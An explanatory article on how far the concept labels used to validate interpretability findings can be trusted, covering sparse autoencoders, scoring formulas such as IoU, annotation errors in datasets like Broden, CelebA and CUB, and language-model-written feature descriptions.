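# How trustworthy are the concept labels used to validate interpretability findings

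## What concept labels are and what they are asked to prove

Interpretability research studies which parts of a neural network carry information about which things, and how the network uses that information to produce an output. A finding is often a claim about one part, such as that a neuron detects cats or that a direction in a language model's internal state represents deception. To check the claim, a researcher needs a record of where cats or deception occur to compare with the part's behaviour.

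A concept label is any statement that a researcher treats as the truth about which concept an input contains or a part of a network represents. Examples include an annotator's tag on a photograph and the phrase "plural nouns" beside an entry in a catalogue of a language model's parts. A wrong label can make a false finding look confirmed or a true one look refuted.

### Units, sparse autoencoders and features

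*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that gives one number per input. That number is the unit's activation, and the unit "fires" when its activation is above zero or above a threshold the researcher sets. The simplest unit is a neuron, one of the small computing elements in a layer. A language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron in it has a separate activation for each token.

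Neurons are hard to label because many of them fire in several unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was typical of the neurons sampled from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a fixed pattern across many neurons) and letting the directions overlap. A single neuron is then part of the patterns for many concepts.

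A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to pull the directions apart. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let $x$ be the list of $n$ activations at one place in the model for one token. An encoder turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds the original from that list:

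$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction. A feature is one of these directions, and its activation on the token is the matching entry in $f(x)$. Training looks for the values that minimise

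$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, adds up the feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero. (The SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models use a variant that counts the active features instead of adding up their activations.)

As a toy example of the sparsity penalty, suppose the model's state is only two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the state exactly from the first two, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 5. Training favours the single feature because its activation of 5 is less than the other two's total of 7. That feature might turn out to fire whenever the text mentions a bridge, but training optimises only for low error and sparsity, so the label "bridge"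 has to come from somewhere else.

Naming the features of a full-size model is a large job. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and together these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, which may leave a good deal that no feature captures. One feature fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. It also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, so labelling it means deciding whether it represents the bridge itself or famous San Francisco sights in general, with the strongest response to the bridge.

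### Where the labels come from

People supplied the early concept labels. *Network Dissection* (2017), a method for image-recognition networks, compares the part of an image where a unit fires with the parts that annotators have marked as containing a concept. Its dataset, Broden, merges five existing image collections. A longer paper on the project, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts 1,197 classes in Broden, with most examples labelled down to the pixel. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a spot on a cat's left front leg. A program chose the colour labels, so even a "human-annotated" dataset may be only partly annotated by people. *Network Dissection* also acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches a sensible concept that is missing from Broden.

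Nobody can annotate data for every concept that millions of features might represent, so researchers now have a language model write the labels. This model, called the explainer, receives passages that strongly activate a unit and briefly describes what they have in common.

The score given to a description is also a label, because readers take a high score as proof that the description is true. A second language model, the scorer, usually does the grading. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a typical pipeline. One call to a language model writes the description from the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Another call receives the description and a mix of samples, and has to sort those that activate the feature from those that don't. The detection score is the share it sorts correctly. In the other common design, the scorer predicts an activation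 for each token, and the simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A unit's label that rests on this kind of evidence is correlational, whatever its source, because its only support is how the unit's activation varies across inputs.

### Two lists over the same inputs

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all these evaluations, whether they use outlined pixels, crowd workers or language-model scorers, amount to comparing two lists. They call this framework NeuronEval and fit 19 existing methods into it. It starts from a probing dataset, the set of inputs on which researchers record a unit's activations. The activation vector $a_k$ lists the activation of unit $k$ on each input. The concept vector $c_t$ lists, for the same inputs in the same order, the extent to which the concept in description $t$ is present. Its entries may be ones and zeros from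 an annotated dataset, the fraction of human raters who saw the concept, or a scorer's predictions. The score depends only on these two lists.

Two descriptions with the same concept vector on the probing dataset must therefore get the same score, no matter which formula the researcher picks or how much the descriptions differ in meaning.

Three of the formulas matter most here. All three need yes-or-no lists, so the researcher first decides what counts as firing (often the top few percent of activations) and what counts as the concept being present. Call the set of inputs that fire the unit $F$ and the set of inputs that fit the description $C$, and write $|F|$ for the number of inputs in $F$. Then

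$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F \cup C|}$$

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that also fire the unit, and recall is the share of inputs firing the unit that also fit the description. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

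Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets and a probing dataset of six animal pictures.

| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neuron fires* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
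| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall, since every picture that fires the neuron does show an animal. "Dog" gets perfect precision, since every dog fires it. Both descriptions are wrong, one too broad and the other too narrow, and only IoU puts "pet" alone at the top. (IoU also passes the sanity tests that Oikarinen and colleagues devised for such formulas, while precision and recall each fail one.)

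The choice of pictures matters as much as the formula. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" and "pet" have identical concept vectors, so every formula gives them the same score. If we add 94 more pictures of wild animals and none of them activates the neuron, the IoU of "animal" drops from 0.5 to 0.03, while its recall stays perfect.

Many studies with human raters nevertheless measure recall, because it takes less work when raters need to look only at inputs that fire the unit. Templeton and colleagues faced the same asymmetry with a language model as judge. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fitted the description for about a thousand activations of each example feature, and the text fitted very well where activations were strong. They called this "specificity", but it is recall, so calling a feature "specific" describes only one column of the table. They reported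 that they had no rigorous method that scaled for testing whether text that fits the description reliably fires the feature, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they showed that the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge fires the bridge feature in several languages. Some papers also swap the words "precision" and "recall", because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept rather than the concept as a predictor of the unit, so readers need to check which share a paper has computed.

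### Four claims that one label may carry

Suppose a description does well on both precision and recall. What has it proved? Templeton and colleagues have a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they describe as representing errors in code, and a reader could take that label to mean any of the following:

- errors in code fire the feature, and other inputs do not;
- the description picks out this feature from others that behave similarly;
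- changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in the way the description implies;
- the model itself uses the feature to represent errors in code when nobody is interfering.

The evidence for the claim about firing is good because it rules out rival descriptions of the feature, which a collection of strongly activating examples would not have done. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. Templeton and colleagues tried the same misspelling in C and Scheme, and the feature fired there too, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. It also fired on division by zero, so it responds to more than misspellings in code.

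None of this shows that the feature is the only one to fit the description, and Templeton and colleagues suspected that many features represent different kinds of code error. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyzed 722 features that human experts had annotated in two small language models. It found that 82.1 percent shared their label with at least one other feature, and that 101 were labeled "plural nouns". A detection score cannot reveal this overlap because it tests a description against one unit at a time. "Plural nouns" may predict very well when a given feature fires, even though 100 other features have the same label. The figures come from one collection, in which the average label is three words long. McCann grants that some of the repetition may be real, with a model representing one concept at several layers, but even then the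 label does not identify the unit.

To find out what a feature does to the output, researchers have to change the feature's activation, which they call an intervention. Templeton and colleagues said that their firing tests could not substitute for this. When they forced the code-error feature to three times its maximum activation on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model predicted the output that the program would have had without the fault. These interventions agreed with the firing tests, but the two kinds of evidence can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but raising it pushes the output towards war. The two themes are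 related (trade war, bidding war), but a description based only on the inputs would mislead anyone who planned to use the feature to control the output. Across the language models tested in the paper, descriptions based on firing inputs were generally better at predicting what fires a feature and worse at predicting its effect on the output, with gaps that reached 15 to 30 percent.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why predictive evidence cannot replace causal evidence. If activations in one layer predict that a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer, but an earlier part of the network may cause both the activations and the refusal. Getting more refusals by changing the activations shows that they affect refusal under the test conditions, but not that they are the mechanism by which the model ordinarily refuses.

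Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found interventions that change a model's answer exactly as predicted, but through a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, illustrate the argument with a model whose state is a list of three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives the state (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1; input B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first number differs between the inputs, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is zero for both, so only the third makes the outputs differ.

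Now a researcher picks the direction that mixes the first and second numbers equally, and sets B's value along it to A's value. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The experiment has succeeded by any ordinary standard, and the direction appears to be where the model stores the difference between A and B. But the third number, which carries that difference to the output when the model runs normally, did not change. The intervention used a signal in a number that the model ignores to change another number that had been idle.

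Conversely, a null result from an intervention is weak grounds for rejecting a label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may carry the same information along two routes, so switching off a unit on one route can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses that unit.

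## Checking a concept dataset annotated by people

A score compares a unit's activations with a concept vector and takes the vector as correct. When the vector comes from human annotators, a reader can ask five things about it, roughly in the order in which mistakes get in:

- who annotated the items;
- how many people judged each one;
- whether the annotators had a definition of the concept and could see it in the item;
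- how the dataset's makers merged votes or sources;
- whether a second dataset gives the unit the same label.

### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

*Network Dissection* labels units in a network by comparing their activations with human annotations in the Broden dataset. It runs every image in the dataset through the network and records a map of each unit's activations, with one number per location. For each unit, it finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all locations in the dataset. It then enlarges the map to the size of the image, marks every pixel above the threshold, and computes the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels that annotators assigned to each concept. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if its IoU exceeds 0.04.

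An IoU of 0.04 is a low bar, because a marked area and an annotated area of the same size can reach it while sharing less than 8 percent of their pixels. The firing threshold is partly responsible for such low scores. A unit that fires at 0.5 percent of locations cannot cover a concept that fills 5 percent of the pixels, so its IoU can't go much above 0.1 even if it fires only on the concept. When scores are this low, modest differences in annotation can change which label a unit gets.

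In the same paper, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also judged the labels. They looked at the 15 images that most activated each unit, with the active regions highlighted, and said whether the label described most of them. The comparison covered only units with a human-written description that raters had already accepted. In the deepest of the five layers tested, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few colours and textures to choose from. Raters saw only strongly activating images, so their approval measures recall alone.

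### Who annotated the items, and how many people judged each one

One person annotated much of Broden. All of its scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, come from ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 photographs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) explain in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* that a single expert outlined and named everything, partly because different annotators tend to give the same thing different names.

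Six months later the expert annotated 61 of the images again, and 82.4 percent of the pixels received the same label as before. The remaining differences were split almost evenly between outlines drawn differently, objects named differently (a "car" that had been a "truck"), and objects outlined only one of the two times. Two experienced outside annotators then labelled 20 images. They differed from the expert on 58.5 and 75 percent of the pixels. For the better of the two, most of the difference came from objects that either the annotator or the expert had left out. The outside annotators outlined an average of 16 regions per image, and the expert outlined 29.

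The expert was far more thorough than the alternative. But the repeat test measures only whether one person is consistent, so it can't reveal a mistake that the expert makes every time. If the expert skipped a small object, a unit that correctly fires on it will get a lower score.

CelebA contains 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Its makers say only that a professional labelling company supplied the labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) first tested how well people agree on these attributes. Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the images for all 40 attributes, and they agreed on at least 95 percent of the images for only 12 attributes. They disagreed three times on "eyeglasses" but 512 times on "high cheekbones", about as often as if they had guessed at random. This part of the audit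 tests the concepts more than the dataset, since there is little point in asking whether a unit detects high cheekbones if people can't agree on who has them.

To test CelebA's labels, Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph of a face. The labels in each pair should be identical, but they differed in 10 pairs for "eyeglasses" and in 860 for "pointy nose", with the other attributes in between. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels for rare attributes are. If an annotator labels one image in ten "yes" at random, the labels for two copies will still agree 82 percent of the time, nearly always because both are "no".

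Finally, two people settled the correct value for at least 500 images with each original answer, for each of the 12 attributes on which people can agree. Of the images labelled "bald", 43.4 percent were wrong. Of those labelled "not bald", only 0.41 percent were. The imbalance can go the other way: 39.2 percent of the images that CelebA denies the label "no beard" do in fact show someone without a beard. (Some of the errors are arguable. More than half of the "wearing necklace" labels failed, but the reviewers judged cropped faces, and the original annotators may have seen the neck.)

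In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen CelebA images for five tags (necklace, necktie, eyeglasses, no beard and smiling) and judged 15 of the images mislabelled. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 9 to 23 percent. An image counts as mislabelled if at least one tag is wrong, so the average error rate per tag may be as low as 3 percent. Even with an average that low, half of the "yes" labels for a rare tag can be wrong, as happened with "wearing necklace". The team works at Cleanlab, which makes software for finding label errors. When that software ranked the images by how likely they were to be mislabelled, 67 of the top 100 were.

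The number of questions per image matters as well as the number of people. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers a photograph and a list of concepts to tick. People found 71.7 percent of the concepts present when the list had eight concepts, but only 56.8 percent when it had 32. CelebA has even more questions per image, with 40 for each face.

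### Whether the concept was defined and visible

In the CelebA test, all three disagreements about eyeglasses involved people with glasses pushed up on their heads, and most disagreements about hats involved scarves and visors. Neither annotator was careless, and a one-line labeling rule would have settled every case.

Widely used datasets often lack explicit labelling rules. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-annotated several of them and found no explicit labelling policy for COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, or KITTI, a collection of street scenes, so the researchers had to infer the rules from the existing labels. *RePOPE* (2025) checked the official answers to a test built on COCO's labels, in which a model has to say whether an object is in a picture. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3 percent were wrong and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous. Of the "no" answers,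 1.7 percent were wrong and 4.3 percent were ambiguous. Many of these problems came from unclear definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car.

Better annotators don't solve the problem. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) attributes many of the faults in ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition dataset, to crowd workers with minimal training. ImageNet allows only one label per picture, so it misses other objects, and some of its classes overlap. For the new labels, the project trained its own staff and told them to mark every visible object. The staff then began finding socks and car wheels so small that they could be identified only from context, and the project had to change its definition of what to annotate.

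These audits all concern images, and their error rates don't carry over to text. Thyagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work that found wrong labels in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. Names are among the easiest concepts in text to define. A label such as "deceptive" is harder to apply because the annotator has to judge what a speaker believes, which isn't visible in the passage.

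### How votes were merged: the case of the CUB birds

CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It is the standard test for concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts such as "has a curved beak" from an image and then predict the species from those concepts. These models are appealing because a person can read the predicted concepts and fix a wrong one to correct the species prediction. Researchers usually report a model's species accuracy and its concept accuracy, which is the share of concept labels it predicts correctly.

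Each photograph has labels from one Mechanical Turk worker, who checked it for 312 attributes and rated their certainty about each from 1 to 4. In 2020 Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models, tried to reduce the noise in these labels by majority vote. They counted an attribute as present in every photograph of a species if workers had marked it in most of them, and as absent from all of them otherwise. They then dropped the attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112. Most later work trains and tests on these species-level labels.

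Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the workers' original answers. The two agree on about 82 percent of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers workers were most certain of discards nearly half the pairs and raises agreement to only 84 percent, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. Often the bird's pose hides the relevant part. Sometimes the worker was wrong, and marked a tail when only the head was in the picture. The vote also removes real differences within a species. If most photographs show the male's plumage, the females are labelled with the male's colours. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept as present that the species-level label marks as absent.

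The CelebA duplicates showed why 82 percent agreement doesn't prove much on its own. A more informative test used simple classifiers to predict the species in each photograph from the workers' answers. The best classifier was right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing, so the answers do carry information about the bird. But the reported accuracy of concept bottleneck models is regularly 70 percent or more, so they must be using information beyond the concepts as the workers recorded them.

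Some of the excess over 37.5 percent may be legitimate. The workers made mistakes, and an exact shade of brown gives a model more information than a "yes" under "brown", so 37.5 percent isn't an upper limit. Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the middle of an imprecise range, and their other experiments suggest that much of the remaining excess comes from recognising the species.

Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, and each species has a different list. A model that recognises the species can therefore get every concept right by looking up the list, without checking a single beak. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would agree with the species-level labels about 82 percent of the time, if the workers' answers were correct. The models in the audit reached about 95 percent. That is why near-perfect concept accuracy can be a warning: on these labels,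 a model gets there by "seeing" tails that are out of the frame. (The figure of 82 percent is a soft limit too. Voting cancels some of the workers' mistakes, so a model with better eyesight than the workers could honestly beat it by some margin.)

Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which part of the image produced the score. They trained it once on the species-level labels and once on the workers' answers, and checked how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part of the bird, in images 224 pixels wide.

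| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on workers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Trained on species-level labels, the model mostly predicted wing colour from the head, because the head is the best clue to the species and the species determines the label. Training on the workers' answers reduced this problem, though it hardly helped with tails and legs. Yet the version trained on species-level labels had a concept accuracy of 90 percent, measured against those labels, compared with 75 percent for the other. Choosing by concept accuracy would therefore favour the version whose predictions depend less on the body parts they name.

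Blurring part of the bird gave a similar result for a concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes on more information about each concept than its visible score. When the researchers blurred the part that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases, and a user watching the concept scores could not have told why.

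The lesson also applies to interpreting ordinary networks. Suppose a researcher finds a unit that matches CUB's species-level labels for "yellow wing" almost perfectly. The unit could detect yellow wings, or it could equally detect the heads of yellow-winged species. The labels favour the second reading because they mark the wing as yellow even when it is hidden, so a true wing detector, which doesn't respond to those images, scores lower.

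### What wrong concept labels do to a model trained on them

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label at random with a fixed probability. On CUB, species accuracy fell from 74.3 percent to 50.4 percent with a fifth of the labels flipped and to 4.0 percent with two fifths flipped. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes, accuracy fell only from 86.5 to 82.3 percent at the lower noise level, but dropped to 41.9 percent at the higher one.

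Average concept accuracy was a poor measure of the damage. At the highest noise level, it was still 85 percent on CUB, but nearly all of the loss in accuracy was in about 23 percent of the concepts. The model was right about these only 40 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the prediction were all among the damaged ones.

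Label errors also weakened human correction, the main selling point of these models. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true label, the model trained on unaltered labels named the species correctly 99.8 percent of the time. The model trained with two fifths of the labels flipped reached only 53.1 percent, because its second stage had learned the wrong meaning for many of the concepts, which correcting the list could not fix. The 99.8 percent figure depends on the standard CUB setup, in which a complete set of correct labels amounts to a code for the species. Someone correcting the list from the photograph would supply something closer to the workers' answers, from which the best classifier named the species correctly 37.5 percent of the time.

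Real label errors are not random, and training can introduce them even when the dataset is perfect. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that training usually involves cropping images at random, which can remove a tail from the image but leave its label in place. They found that mislabelled concepts reduced performance by up to 25 percent in some cases. To limit the harm from wrong labels, they proposed a training loss that assumes only that the given label is better than the model's own guess.

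### Whether another dataset gives the same label

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on one scene-recognition network, once with Broden's ADE20K images and once with its Pascal images. In both runs, 123 neurons passed the 0.04 cut-off. They report in the main text that 60 of these received very different labels, but the full list in the appendix has 69. About half of the labels therefore changed substantially with the dataset.

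Some label changes are harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant", but others are not. Neuron 239 is labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K (IoU 0.069) and a horse detector with Pascal (0.171). Neuron 257 is labelled a detector of either tents or buses. Both labels would be right if a neuron responded to both things, but the researchers found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both of their concepts.

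The method can only choose from the concepts in a dataset, in the settings where they appear. Dogs are in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. If a neuron responds to a shape or texture that has no name in either dataset, the method will assign it the closest label available in whichever dataset is used.

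Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. They tested this method on only one network, so the rate of one in two may not hold elsewhere. The check takes little effort, though, and a label that changes from "pool table" to "horse" should not support a finding about either.

### How many points a perfect neuron loses

Suppose a neuron fires on every input that contains a concept and on no others, so its true precision, recall and IoU are all 1. The concept is present in 200 of 10,000 inputs, or 2 percent. Good annotators label the inputs, missing 10 percent of those that contain the concept and wrongly marking 1 percent of those that don't.

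The annotators find 180 of the 200 inputs that have the concept and wrongly mark 98 of the other 9,800, so 278 inputs have the label. The neuron fires on 180 of those, so the measured precision is 180/278, or about 0.65. Of the 200 inputs that fire the neuron, 180 have the label, so recall is 0.90. The IoU is 180 divided by the 298 inputs that fire the neuron or have the label, or about 0.60.

The small error rate does most of the damage, because it applies to so many more inputs. In general, if $p$ is the share of inputs with the concept, $m$ the share of those that annotators miss, and $e$ the share of the rest that they wrongly mark, a perfect neuron gets

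$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)e}, \qquad \text{recall} = 1-m, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p+(1-p)e}$$

With the same annotators, the result depends heavily on how common the concept is:

| Concept present in | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of inputs | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2% of inputs | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.2% of inputs | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

CelebA shows that these numbers are realistic. About 3 percent of the images in its duplicate pairs are labeled "bald". At the error rates that Wu and colleagues found, 302 of 10,000 such images would have the label, 171 of them correctly, and another 40 would show bald people without it. A neuron that detected baldness perfectly would have an IoU of 171/342, or 0.50, with the label. A reader who saw that score would probably conclude that the neuron was only loosely related to baldness.

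IoU is especially vulnerable to missing labels because it penalizes descriptions that are too narrow, which is also what makes it useful. In one test of scoring formulas, Oikarinen and colleagues delete half of a concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and a formula passes if its score falls. IoU passes because a perfect neuron's score drops from 1 to 0.5. But it would drop just as far if the description were right and the annotators had missed half the cases, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

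### When noisy labels still rank units correctly

One defense of human labels, even if they contain errors, is that researchers seldom need a unit's true score. They usually want to know which unit matches a concept best, and wrong labels lower every unit's score. In Network Dissection, the number of distinct concepts that a layer's units matched fell by 80 percent when the researchers randomly rotated the layer's activations, which keeps all the information but mixes the neurons together. The labels were the same before and after, so label errors are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

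The reply is sound under conditions that we can state exactly. Let $q$ be the share of a unit's firing inputs that truly contain the concept. If the annotators' errors have nothing to do with the unit, its measured recall is

$$q(1-m) + (1-q)e = e + q(1-m-e)$$

This rises with $q$ whenever $m + e < 1$, so the ranking of units by recall stays the same on a large enough dataset. Their ranking by IoU also stays the same if the units fire equally often. Network Dissection roughly ensures this by making every unit fire at 0.5 percent of locations.

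Noisy labels can reverse the ranking of two units that fire on different numbers of inputs. For the earlier concept with 200 true cases, a unit that fires on 100 of them and nothing else has a true IoU of 0.50. A unit that fires on all 200 and on 210 other inputs has a true IoU of 0.49. Against the noisy labels, the first would score about 0.31 and the second about 0.36.

Label errors can, however, change how several concepts rank for one unit, because each concept has its own error rates, and this ranking determines the unit's label. The perfect neuron above had an IoU of 0.60 with its own concept. Suppose the dataset also has a cleanly labelled, broader concept that covers the same 200 inputs and 100 more. The neuron's IoU with the broader concept is 200/300, or 0.67, so the neuron gets the wrong label.

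The condition most likely to fail in practice is that label errors are independent of the unit's activations. Random flips meet this condition. When Park and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels, the most important concepts for the species they examined mostly kept their order, but they lost it when two fifths were flipped. Human mistakes have causes, and the unit may respond to those same causes. If annotators mark people with very short hair as bald, a unit that fires on both very short hair and baldness will score higher than a true baldness detector. On CUB's species-level labels, a unit that recognises species will score higher than one that detects wings. More data can't help, because the new labels repeat the same mistake.

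Rechecking the inputs on which the neuron and the labels disagree can help. In the worked example, there are only 118 of these among the 10,000 inputs. A careful person could review them in an afternoon and find that the neuron was right every time. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the inputs on which the neuron and the labels agree, since a neuron that has picked up the annotators' mistakes will agree with the labels where they are wrong.

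## Checking a description written by a language model

An explainer can only describe what researchers show it, so checking its description starts with the evidence it received. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published an open-source pipeline with the usual steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and record every feature's activations.
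2. For each feature, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Put markers around the firing tokens and list their activations after the excerpt.
4. Ask the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) for a concise description of what the excerpts have in common.
5. Store the answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, as the feature's description.

This costs about $200 per million features. One feature fired on "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and the explainer described it as responding to words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

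A 32-token excerpt can't show a pattern that depends on text a page earlier, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, so the set-up rules out descriptions of such patterns. They also tell the explainer in its prompt that it needn't mention uninformative examples. This keeps descriptions short, but it lets the explainer ignore excerpts that don't fit.

### Strongest examples or the whole range

Early pipelines showed the explainer only the strongest examples. In 2023, OpenAI researchers ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and gave GPT-4 the 20 that most activated each neuron, because they had found that strong examples worked better than random ones (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

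For instance, the texts that most strongly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature are about the bridge, so an explainer given only those texts has no evidence that the feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on a feature's strongest examples with descriptions based on its whole activation range, for more than 500 features. They tested each description on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 that did not. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and better at ruling out excerpts that did not activate the feature, but they were worse at recognising weak activations and less accurate on average. Sampling the whole range, however, can produce descriptions too broad to mean much. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of vision neurons that used crowd workers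 as judges, also attributes overly specific descriptions to methods that look only at highly activating inputs.

If a language model writes a description from the strongest examples and researchers score it only on the strongest examples, the score won't show whether the description fits weaker ones. Readers therefore need to know how both sets were chosen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives the language model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

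### Which corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), the best-known warning about the choice of corpus, predates SAEs. It examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to those that described historical events or opened with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher using only one of these corpora would have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

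Across four corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's space of internal states, and similar sentences sit close together within that region. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents anything. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 random directions.

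SAE features were supposed to mix fewer unrelated concepts than neurons do, and Paulo and colleagues found that average scores barely changed when they used a different corpus from the one that trained the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) also found fairly stable averages, but the features with the best scores changed with the corpus. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile and the ten with the highest on C4, both collections of general text, overlapped less than chance would predict. Specialisation may explain why a feature scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, but it is a poor explanation for a difference between two such similar corpora. The wording of the descriptions stayed much the same throughout, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the instability.

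A corpus can also contain no text that activates a given feature. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15 percent never fired on the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. When they switched to the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1 percent.

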